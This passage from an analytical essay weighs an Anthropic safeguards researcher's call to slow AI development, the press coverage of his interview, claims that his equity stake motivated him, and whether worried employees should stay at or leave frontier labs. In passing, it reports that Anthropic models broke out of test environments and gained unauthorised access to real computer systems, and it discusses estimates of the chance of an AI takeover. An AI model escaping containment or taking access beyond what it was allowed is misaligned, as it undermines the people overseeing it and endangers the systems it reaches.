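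He does not address the people who would die in those three months, and the argument supports a short waiting period better than it supports slowing development to a quarter of its pace. Under Lin's proposal, users would be three months behind where they would otherwise have been after four months, and nine months behind after a year. But they would keep the models they already had. Doctors and biologists could spend the slowdown learning to use them well, and companies could exempt specialised medical systems that do little to bring superhuman AI closer.

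Some supporters of slowing down want a much smaller slowdown than Lin does. Dean Ball signed the July letter and wrote that the slowdown he had in mind was temporary, with progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Under that kind of slowdown, new treatments would reach patients later than in an AI explosion but could still come sooner than at today's pace.

Anthropic already accepts a trade of this kind in its safeguards, Lin's area of work. Its biology filters are deliberately too broad, so they block legitimate researchers. Mowshowitz defends them even if more than 99 percent of the blocked requests are harmless, because he doesn't think a cure for cancer would make up for a new pandemic. He estimates a roughly 5 percent chance of a serious biological incident in the following 12 months.

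### Where the disagreement lies

The evidence for Lin's first two steps is strong. Companies admit that competition makes them rush, and in July 2026 one of the richest took at least a week to notice what its own agents were doing. A slowdown would also give safety researchers longer with every new model, and it is reasonable to expect this to help, provided that outsiders can see how companies use the extra time.

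Most of the dispute is about the two steps that the press accounts leave out. Lin's critics can accept everything he reportedly said about testing and still reject a slowdown, because they expect China or a less careful company to take the lead. The downsides of delay matter most to people who think the danger is small. Amodei and Lifland both think it is large, and they disagree mainly about whether the United States can gain enough time on its own. That depends on how many years alignment will take, which nobody knows.

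## How the press reported the warning and whether a financial interest discredits it

Few people who learned of the interview from the press would have known that Lin wanted AI companies to slow down. Free Press Journal put the request in its headline, after the prediction about jobs. Wilkins's headline in Futurism paired the jobs prediction with Anthropic's IPO, and Gupta's in IBTimes India paired it with a date 15 months away. IBTimes UK put jobs in its headline and the IPO in the line below. Only IT之家, whose article the Chinese portal ifeng carried, left jobs out of its headline and led with the forecast that AI will surpass top experts by the end of 2027.

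The coverage understandably focused on jobs. Lin called job losses the most predictable effect of AI, and one of the 17 November posts that Mark reproduces had already reduced the interview to the line about unemployability. Most readers also have a job, while very few have any idea how fast an AI company does research.

The articles in Free Press Journal, Futurism and IT之家 also differ in what they kept further down.

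| | Free Press Journal | Wilkins | IT之家 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly superhuman AI by about the end of 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The date is Lin's own forecast, not Anthropic's | Yes | No | No |
| Nearly everyone becomes unemployable | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a possibility |
| Robots have to come first | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI takeover is less than 50 percent likely | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 percent chance that AI removes humanity from the equation | Yes | No | No |
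| AI companies should cut research to a quarter of its pace | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic employees hold equity | No | Yes | No |

Free Press Journal gives by far the most complete account of what Lin said, but it doesn't mention that his employer was going public that same day. Wilkins mentions the shares but leaves out Lin's call for a slowdown. None of the three articles reports both, so someone who read only one couldn't weigh Lin's request against his financial interest.

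The omission in the Futurism article is more serious, because Wilkins accuses Lin of promoting Anthropic's product to investors. Lin's request that Anthropic and its rivals do much less research is the part of the interview that least fits this accusation. Werdmuller, who took Lin's words from Wilkins, makes a similar accusation and doesn't mention the request either.

### Whether Lin predicted mass unemployability within "mere months"

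According to Wilkins, Lin thinks that nearly all humans will become permanently unemployable "in a span of mere months". No published quotation from Lin supports that timescale. In the passage Wilkins quotes, people first move to a new occupation "briefly" and become unemployable "sometime after that". The longer quotation in GOLIKEHELLMACHINE doesn't mention months either.

However, IT之家 reported that Lin considers mass unemployment in 2027 extremely unlikely because robots can't spread that fast.

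Wilkins may have taken the 1.3 years that Lin gave for superhuman AI and applied it to jobs. He may also have relied on Lin's warning that AI will be more capable than "you, personally, very soon", which is about ability, not employment. More generously, Wilkins may have meant how long the change would take once it began. Even then, building the robots would take too long, unless AI first makes manufacturing enormously faster.

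The headline adds another confusion by saying people will become unemployable "After Its IPO". Lin does not mention the IPO in any sentence Wilkins quotes.

These errors make the accusation more persuasive than it should be. A man who says everyone on Earth will be out of work within months, just as his company sells its shares, sounds like a salesman who will say anything. Lin's actual forecast is still extreme, but it includes a condition that would delay the outcome for years, and a salesman would have had little reason to include it.

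### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November, three days after Palisade published the video, that it had priced its shares at $83. They began trading on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. The company and some existing shareholders together offered 980 million shares. Compton (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* that the price was above Anthropic's target range of $70 to $78. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

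The shares opened at $111.50 on the first morning and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. They lost much of that gain by the end of the day, closing at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, which also reports that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows at the same time.

The fall continued into the following week. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) attributes it to a wider sell-off in technology shares. Reuters also reports that the IPO raised a record $93.5 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the price touched $75.61 on 24 November and closed at $81.91.

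Anyone who sold that day missed a quick recovery. The shares were back at $112.71 by the morning of 2 December (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026). Two days later they reached a record $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within minutes of the market opening (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

### What Wilkins and Werdmuller accuse Lin of

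Wilkins argues that Lin is among those who benefit from "scaremongering quotes like this". Anthropic pays its employees partly in equity, and the shares were about to become much easier to sell. Wilkins argues that investors will want more of the stock if they think an AI is more powerful, so Lin had a vested interest in "juicing" the product with frightening claims.

Werdmuller also points to the timing, but he focuses mainly on the product. He writes that telling people days before an IPO that AI will defeat them makes the technology look more powerful and valuable, and makes them feel they will be left behind if they don't use it. In his account, customers' fear raises Anthropic's sales whether or not investors share it.

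Neither of them sets out the argument in full. To discredit what Lin said, it has to go something like this:

1. Lin had a financial stake in Anthropic.
2. His remarks would tend to make that stake more valuable.
3. The prospect of gain moved him to make the remarks, or to exaggerate them.
4. So his claims are unreliable.

Both writers also reject Lin's forecasts for reasons unrelated to his shares. Wilkins says there is little evidence so far that AI is destroying jobs, and Werdmuller agrees.

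### Lin's stake

The first step, that Lin has a financial stake in Anthropic, is very probably true, though nobody outside the company can say how large the stake is. Wilkins acknowledges that Anthropic's IPO filings don't itemise what individual employees or departments own. He relies on the general fact that employees receive equity, and on a Reuters headline about the IPO creating thousands of millionaires. GOLIKEHELLMACHINE makes the same assumption and suggests that Lin dry his tears with $100 bills.

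Lin joined Anthropic around March 2025, when the company announced a funding round that valued it at $61.5 billion. The IPO valued it at about 24 times as much. The share price rose by less than that because the company issued many new shares in between, but equity granted to Lin in his first months would still have multiplied in value.

Most of that gain came before anyone heard the interview, and Lin may also have been unable to collect it at the time. Companies commonly forbid employees to sell shares for up to six months after an IPO. If Anthropic did the same and Lin was not among the existing shareholders who sold in the offering, he could not sell until the spring of 2027 and would have earned nothing from a scare that lifted the shares for a few days in November.

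### Whether the remarks would raise the share price

Some of what Lin said could appeal to an investor. If AI can soon do almost any expert's work, the companies that sell it could collect a large part of what employers now pay in wages.

Versions of this idea predate Lin's interview. Parmy Olson, the Bloomberg columnist who later found Amodei's September warning too weak, argued in April that AI companies' talk of doom works as "a paradoxical marketing strategy". In a passage that Wilkins quotes, she concludes that fear is "the ultimate sales pitch", particularly to industries that expect AI to disrupt them. A bank that is afraid of AI, for example, buys it anyway because it fears falling behind its competitors. Olson was criticising the industry seven months before Lin's interview, so her column is not evidence about him. Her two columns are consistent, since a company can profit from frightening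 people and still do too little about the danger.

Other things Lin said are less useful as marketing. A government that expects mass unemployment may tax AI companies heavily to pay for welfare, and Amodei himself has proposed taxing "relevant companies". An AI takeover could leave shareholders with nothing. Fear can attract customers to a product but also make the company a riskier investment, so an employee with shares would gain only if the extra sales outweighed the added risk.

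Slowing research to a quarter of its pace would hurt Anthropic badly if it acted alone, because its rivals would soon have better models. The effect is less obvious if every company slowed down together. Suppose all of Anthropic's value comes from profits that depend on superhuman AI, and the slowdown delays those profits by 3.9 years. An investor who discounts future money at 10 percent a year would value the company about 31 percent lower, a loss of around $465 billion from the IPO valuation. If only half its value depends on superhuman AI, the loss is half as large.

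However, a joint slowdown would save the companies money. In a headline linked at the foot of Wilkins's article, Futurism mocks Anthropic for boasting that it would be profitable if one ignored the cost of developing AI. Doing less research would reduce that cost. Existing models would also stay competitive for longer, and newcomers might find it harder to catch up if the slowdown applied to them too.

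Roughly this suspicion lies behind a charge by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks was attacking that plan, which included testing requirements and government powers, not Lin, who reportedly appealed to companies and asked for no law. A joint slowdown might still protect the leading companies, so Lin's request would not necessarily cost Anthropic money.

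It is much clearer that investors would not have expected the request to succeed. If they had given it a 1 percent chance of causing the full $465 billion loss, the share price should have fallen by about 26 cents, and the price routinely moved by several dollars in a day.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to believe that Lin's interview raised the share price. A rise of just 1 percent would have gained an employee with $5 million in shares $50,000. That is a lot of money to most people, but the interview would have had to add $15 billion to Anthropic's value, and it was an hour-long video in which a member of technical staff repeated concerns that his chief executive had published at length.

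Anthropic itself had already given investors a more severe warning than Lin's. Another headline that Wilkins links to describes Anthropic as apparently the first company to list its shares while warning that it could wipe out humanity. US law requires a company selling shares to tell buyers about serious risks, and a company that leaves one out can be sued. The lawyers who draft such warnings want to protect the company, so a warning in a filing doesn't prove that anyone there worries about it. But investors could read about the possibility without Lin. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction had also been in the news since September.

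Most of the English-language coverage came too late to affect what Anthropic received for its shares. Anthropic fixed the IPO price on the afternoon of 18 November, New York time, and Free Press Journal and Gupta published their articles several hours later. Wilkins' article links to a report of the price, so it also came afterwards. The video and the clips came out early enough that they could have affected the price, and some small investors who never open a filing may have seen a clip of Lin on X.

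The later trading cannot show whether the interview affected Anthropic's share price. The shares rose by a third at the opening, fell below the IPO price within a week and then reached a record, while technology shares in general were volatile. Reuters notes that investors treat Anthropic as a proxy for the AI industry, so its shares react to news about many other companies. A 1 percent effect from one interview would be undetectable among these movements.

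### Whether money moved him

The evidence for the third step is the video's publication date, which Lin may not have chosen. Palisade published the video and had its own reason to, since it wants the public to take the risk of AI takeover seriously. Judging by Lin's figure of 1.3 years, the conversation may have taken place as early as September. If so, anyone timing the remarks for the IPO would have needed to know the IPO's date two months ahead and persuade Palisade to wait.

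Anthropic had good reason to stay quiet that week. US securities rules restrict how a company may promote itself between filing for an IPO and selling the shares, and regulators can treat publicity outside the official prospectus as an improper offer. Lawyers therefore tend to tell staff to say as little as possible. An employee speaking for himself might have ignored that advice or never thought about it, but the legal risk makes a coordinated marketing campaign unlikely.

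Money can influence people without their planning it. Someone whose savings depend on AI becoming extraordinarily powerful may find it easier to believe that it will, and may spend every day among colleagues with the same financial stake and the same belief. A critic who made this argument would not need to call Lin a liar, and the accusation would be much harder to refute.

It would be hard to confirm that owning shares influenced Lin's belief, because the belief may have come first. People who expect AI to change everything are more likely than others to apply to Anthropic, and the shares come with the job. Lin's earlier work on alignment and AI control is what one would expect if he was worried from the start.

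In June, five months before the interview, Finbarr Timbers defended the AI industry's warnings as sincere. His defence isn't about Lin in particular, and it answers only the third step. Sincerity would clear Lin of trying to manipulate investors, but sincere people often make bad forecasts.

Lin could help by saying what he owns, when he gave the interview and whether anyone at Anthropic approved it. As of early December, he, Anthropic and Palisade are not known to have replied publicly to the criticism, and neither Wilkins nor Werdmuller quotes a response from any of them.

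Writers on AI safety also seem to have paid little attention to the interview. In *AI #196*, his roundup of 26 November, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Patel's interview with Paul Christiano, which came out a day after Lin's. He had already written a whole post about the Christiano interview. He doesn't name Lin in the roundup's introduction or its long table of contents. This may not reflect a low opinion of Lin, since Christiano is far better known and gave more detailed reasons. But because these writers said little about Lin's interview, most of the argument about his motives came from people who already disliked his message.

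### Whether a stake makes the claims unreliable

Suppose the first three steps were all true and Lin spoke up to make himself richer. His motive should matter more for claims that rely more heavily on his word.

In one extreme case from the same month, a company's financial interest had no bearing on whether a result was right. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Anthropic had a strong financial reason to want this result, but the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

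Readers can check some of Lin's claims without relying on his judgment. They can examine whether companies rush their testing, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that they do, no matter who mentions it. They can also work out that replacing physical labour would take billions of robots. But Lin published no calculation for his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, so a reader who adopts it is trusting his judgment, and it is reasonable to trust a person less when he may profit from being believed.

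Distrusting Lin's prediction is not a reason to believe the opposite. A reader might think there is a 20 percent chance that superhuman AI will arrive by early 2028. She might also assume that somebody in Lin's job would predict this 60 percent of the time if it were going to happen and 30 percent of the time if it were not. After hearing his prediction, she should raise her estimate to 33 percent. If she then learns that his shares would have led him to make the prediction whatever the facts were, the prediction is no longer evidence either way, and she should return to 20 percent but go no lower.

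Werdmuller goes further and assures readers that AI will not defeat them "any time soon". He may be right, but the date of the IPO is not evidence about AI. The evidence he offers is that superintelligence has not appeared yet and that machines can't write a moving poem. Wilkins at least makes a testable claim, that even the best models are "laughably unproductive" at work. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that models write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

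Lin's stake also gives readers a reason to discount his forecast of very powerful AI, which makes Anthropic's product look more impressive. But it gives them some reason to take his call for a slowdown more seriously, because a slowdown could cost his employer a great deal. Courts similarly give extra credit to a statement that harms the person who made it. Lin's call deserves only modest extra credit, because he lost nothing by asking for something that companies were unlikely to do, and a safety researcher may gain standing among his peers by asking.

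Comparing people who own shares with people who don't is one way to check whether shares distort forecasts. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, gives a risk of human extinction similar to Lin's 20 percent. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, is much more confident than Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, that superhuman AI will arrive before 2029. DeepMind's parent company pays many of its staff partly in shares, so if money were the main influence, Erdil should be the more confident of the two. Three people are far too few to settle the question, and former employees may still own shares, but these three people's views don't match their financial interests in the way Wilkins' argument implies.

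## Calling for a slowdown while working at a frontier company

Even if money had nothing to do with what Lin said, a reader could wonder why someone who wants AI companies to do a quarter as much research works for one of them. No published account of the interview gives his answer. Free Press Journal describes his jobs at Anthropic, but not why he took them or why he stays.

His position is consistent because he called on AI companies in general to slow down, and Anthropic would do little for safety by slowing down alone. Someone can likewise favour higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because one person's cheque would change almost nothing. But unlike a taxpayer who waits for everyone else, an employee might do harm in the meantime if his work helps his company move faster.

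### Three courses open to a worried employee

An employee who thinks the company is moving dangerously fast can:

1. stay, work on safety and raise objections internally;
2. stay and speak publicly; or
3. resign and speak publicly.

Lin took the second course when he talked to Palisade. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, had taken the same course in September. He gave his estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This is striking because finding such a plan is largely his team's job.

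The first course is hard to compare with the others because it leaves little public evidence. If an engineer persuades a manager to delay a release by a month, outsiders usually don't hear about it. Interviews and resignations are public, so outsiders can easily overrate their effect.

### Why Jacob Coxon resigned

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because it took safety more seriously, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注* (2026).

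In his resignation thread on X, Coxon writes that many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in what is at stake. He says people at Anthropic have, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they try to get to superintelligence first despite the risk. Coxon calls this "a hubristic gamble" and says a private company shouldn't be launching it from Slack, a workplace chat program. He thinks trying to solve alignment at top speed would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better option.

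Coxon thinks the attack on Hugging Face has made agreements between US companies on the pace of AI development more viable. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, and says that doing so may require costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Such a ban would be a pause, so Coxon is prepared to go further than Lin.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Lin's interview led to only a handful of articles.

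A resignation is easy to understand, even for people who know nothing about alignment, and it removes some grounds for suspicion. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, writes that AI companies are flawed messengers about AI risk because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or trying to capture regulators. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Someone who has left the industry is harder to accuse of these things, though he may still own shares.

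But Coxon could resign only once, and he no longer sees what happens inside Anthropic, so what he knows will soon be out of date. Lin can give another interview next year about future models. Coxon seems to see the value of this, because he ended his thread by asking researchers still at the companies whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Two months later, Lin did roughly what Coxon had asked.

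### What the July open letter asked for

The largest group of employees to speak publicly while staying in their jobs did so on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Clark later put the number at about 1,337 in *Import AI 467*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. It says progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, so society may need "the option to buy time". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this.

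Reporters disagreed about what that meant. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) correctly describes a request for tools to slow AI down if it ever becomes necessary. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), misstates this as a call to slow down now.

| | Lin | July letter | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
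| Who should act | AI companies | The US government, as part of an international effort | US AI companies, by agreement; he names nobody to impose a ban |
| When | Now | If it becomes necessary, once the tools exist | No date given |
| How much to slow down | To about a quarter of the current pace | No figure | Possibly a temporary ban on improving capabilities |

Signing the letter was also much less risky than doing what Lin did, because an employee who signed was mostly agreeing with the company's leaders. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement from OpenAI that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

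The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would support Lin. Some clearly want more than the letter requests. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that a slower pace would give the world badly needed time, and that people must coordinate to slow the race down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to do this voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

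### The case for building what you fear

According to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, Anthropic reasons that it should go ahead of less careful rivals, find the dangers and report them. On this view, someone worried about the dangers should want to work at Anthropic, because people there will find them first.

Amodei adds that a company at the frontier has far more influence over its rivals' safety practices. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but concedes that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

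Anthropic's record on reporting dangers is mixed. In the summer of 2026, it announced that its models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Toner's account would lead one to expect this kind of warning. But Anthropic also wrote to Congress that a misconfiguration best explained such incidents and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. Nathan Calvin includes the letter in his list of complaints, which Mowshowitz discusses, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

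Shaya Zarkesh makes a more basic objection to the strategy. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits Amodei with "an immense care for the world" and does not accuse the company's leaders of bad faith. The objection is that people who sincerely believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals will see keeping it ahead as a good deed, and will more easily excuse a compromise on safety that keeps it there. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it was to justify any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

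As evidence, Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to research capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and finally came to see advancing it as desirable. Its responsible scaling policy changed in the same direction. Since February 2026, according to Huxiu, Anthropic has promised to delay development only if it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant, which means it never has to delay while it is behind another company, however dangerous its models are.

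Anthropic sometimes accepts falling behind a little. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay to the company's next pretraining run, and that the delay could grow longer in January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. This counts against a strong version of Zarkesh's claim, in which Anthropic never gives up any of its lead, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a delay long enough to lose the lead.

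### What safety staff do for the company

Critics of staying also argue that safety researchers lend credibility to a company they are trying to restrain and help it release products.

Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and worked there on pretraining, which makes models more capable. The safety staff who earned that reputation had unintentionally helped the company recruit someone to speed up its AI development. A safety researcher who publicly says there is no plan, as Hubinger did, gives the company less credibility than one who says nothing.

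Lin's own job illustrates the second complaint. If Anthropic can block requests about biological weapons, it can release a model that it might otherwise have to hold back, so good safeguards can speed up a model's release as well as make it safer.

But only part of this depends on Lin, because Anthropic would hire somebody else if he left. Suppose that hiring took three months and the new person was 90 percent as effective. Over two years, Anthropic would lose three months of Lin's work and a tenth of the other 21 months, or about five months. On these invented numbers, Lin's staying adds only about a fifth of the safety that his work seems to add. The same goes for any harm he does by helping Anthropic ship, so replacement weakens the cases for staying and leaving about equally.

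If Anthropic wouldn't release a model until its safeguards were ready, those five months would delay the release, but if it went ahead anyway, they would make the model more dangerous without slowing anything down. Anthropic has delayed models for safety before, so Lin's departure might delay a release slightly. It would do much less to slow research inside the company, where AI systems can help build their successors without handling any requests from the public.

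Replacement matters much less for public speech. Whoever took over Lin's job would block much the same requests but might never give an interview. Anthropic can find another pretraining researcher, but that person won't necessarily write a thread that 100 million people see. This is a reason for employees to speak out rather than stay silent, but it doesn't show whether they should do so from inside or outside the company.

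The argument also works only for one person at a time. If several hundred experienced researchers left together, Anthropic couldn't replace them in three months. Companies use the same reasoning when they keep racing because a less careful rival would take their place.

### How far Anthropic's staff disagree

Anthropic employees who speak publicly mostly agree that AI is dangerous. According to Fortune, two current employees backed Coxon's post. Several co-founders signed the July letter. In a comment on the letter, Will Yager, another Anthropic employee, compared AI to splitting the atom and said the world should take the time to get it right.

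They differ much more in the conclusions they draw. Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but has stayed at Anthropic and thinks it is trying its best. Lin wants a much larger slowdown than any Amodei has specified. Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

These few people may not be typical of employees at a large company. Coxon says many executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press than they do in private, where he has heard them express fear. If so, their public statements understate how worried they are. But employees who think the pace is about right have little reason to post about it.

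Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, which could mean that most of the staff are content with its strategy or that they rarely hear it challenged. After leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations over three months with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and came away with stronger doubts. Those conversations may have corrected a one-sided view or replaced it with another, since people in AI safety and journalism are probably more critical of Anthropic than most.

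### What an employee is in a position to know

Hubinger wrote in his post that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He was reporting on work he leads, so few people could know better. He also estimated the chance of extinction, which is a judgment about the future. His experience makes that judgment worth hearing, but nobody can observe the answer from inside Anthropic.

Lin's statement that competition leaves too little time for safety testing is mostly one he can check firsthand, because he works on safeguards and can see whether people finish their tests before a release. It would be stronger with an example, such as a test that Anthropic cut from four weeks to one, but the published accounts don't include any.

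Even on working conditions, one employee sees only part of a company. Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role for several months between October 2022 and May 2023. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he warns that he has "very little idea" of what was or is happening there overall, and that it is now a huge organisation with many silos and secrets. Coxon's time at Anthropic was short too, though he could compare it with OpenAI. Coxon worked on pretraining, Zarkesh on research infrastructure and Lin on safeguards, yet all three describe the same pressure. Their accounts aren't fully independent, since they may have read the same essays and had the same conversations, but together they are better evidence than any one alone.

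Lin can see some of the evidence for his forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive at work, because Anthropic staff can watch AI speed up AI research. METR has reported on the size of that speedup at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project used METR's findings to estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that, by the end of 2027, AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is very close to Lin's forecast.

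Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings but thinks this conclusion goes too far. The acceleration inside Anthropic is evidence that AI can automate AI research. But superhuman ability in every field may also require things that faster AI research can't supply, such as data from those fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled whether it exists. If it does, Lin's job gives him a good view of progress in programming but little special insight into filmmaking or politics, two of his own examples.

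His prediction that people will become permanently unemployable is even further from anything he can observe at work, because it depends on wages, the cost of robots and what governments do.

### What employees are free to say

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote an open letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill reported their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked the companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to support a culture of open criticism.

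Hubinger's post shows that by 2026 a senior Anthropic employee could say something very unflattering about the company under his own name. Others are more careful. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith says that he showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and stresses that he speaks only for himself. Vendrov says that he chose which memories to share partly to respect the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed.

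Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report lawbreaking or a specific danger, and often only if they report it to a regulator or to someone inside the company. A forecast about jobs or an opinion about how fast companies should do research doesn't fit either category. An employee who gives an interview like Lin's therefore depends heavily on what his employer will tolerate.

Confidentiality also affects which claims reach the public. An employee can usually give his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover without revealing a secret, but he may not be free to describe a failed test or rushed release that led him to it. Outsiders could learn far more from those details than from the estimate.
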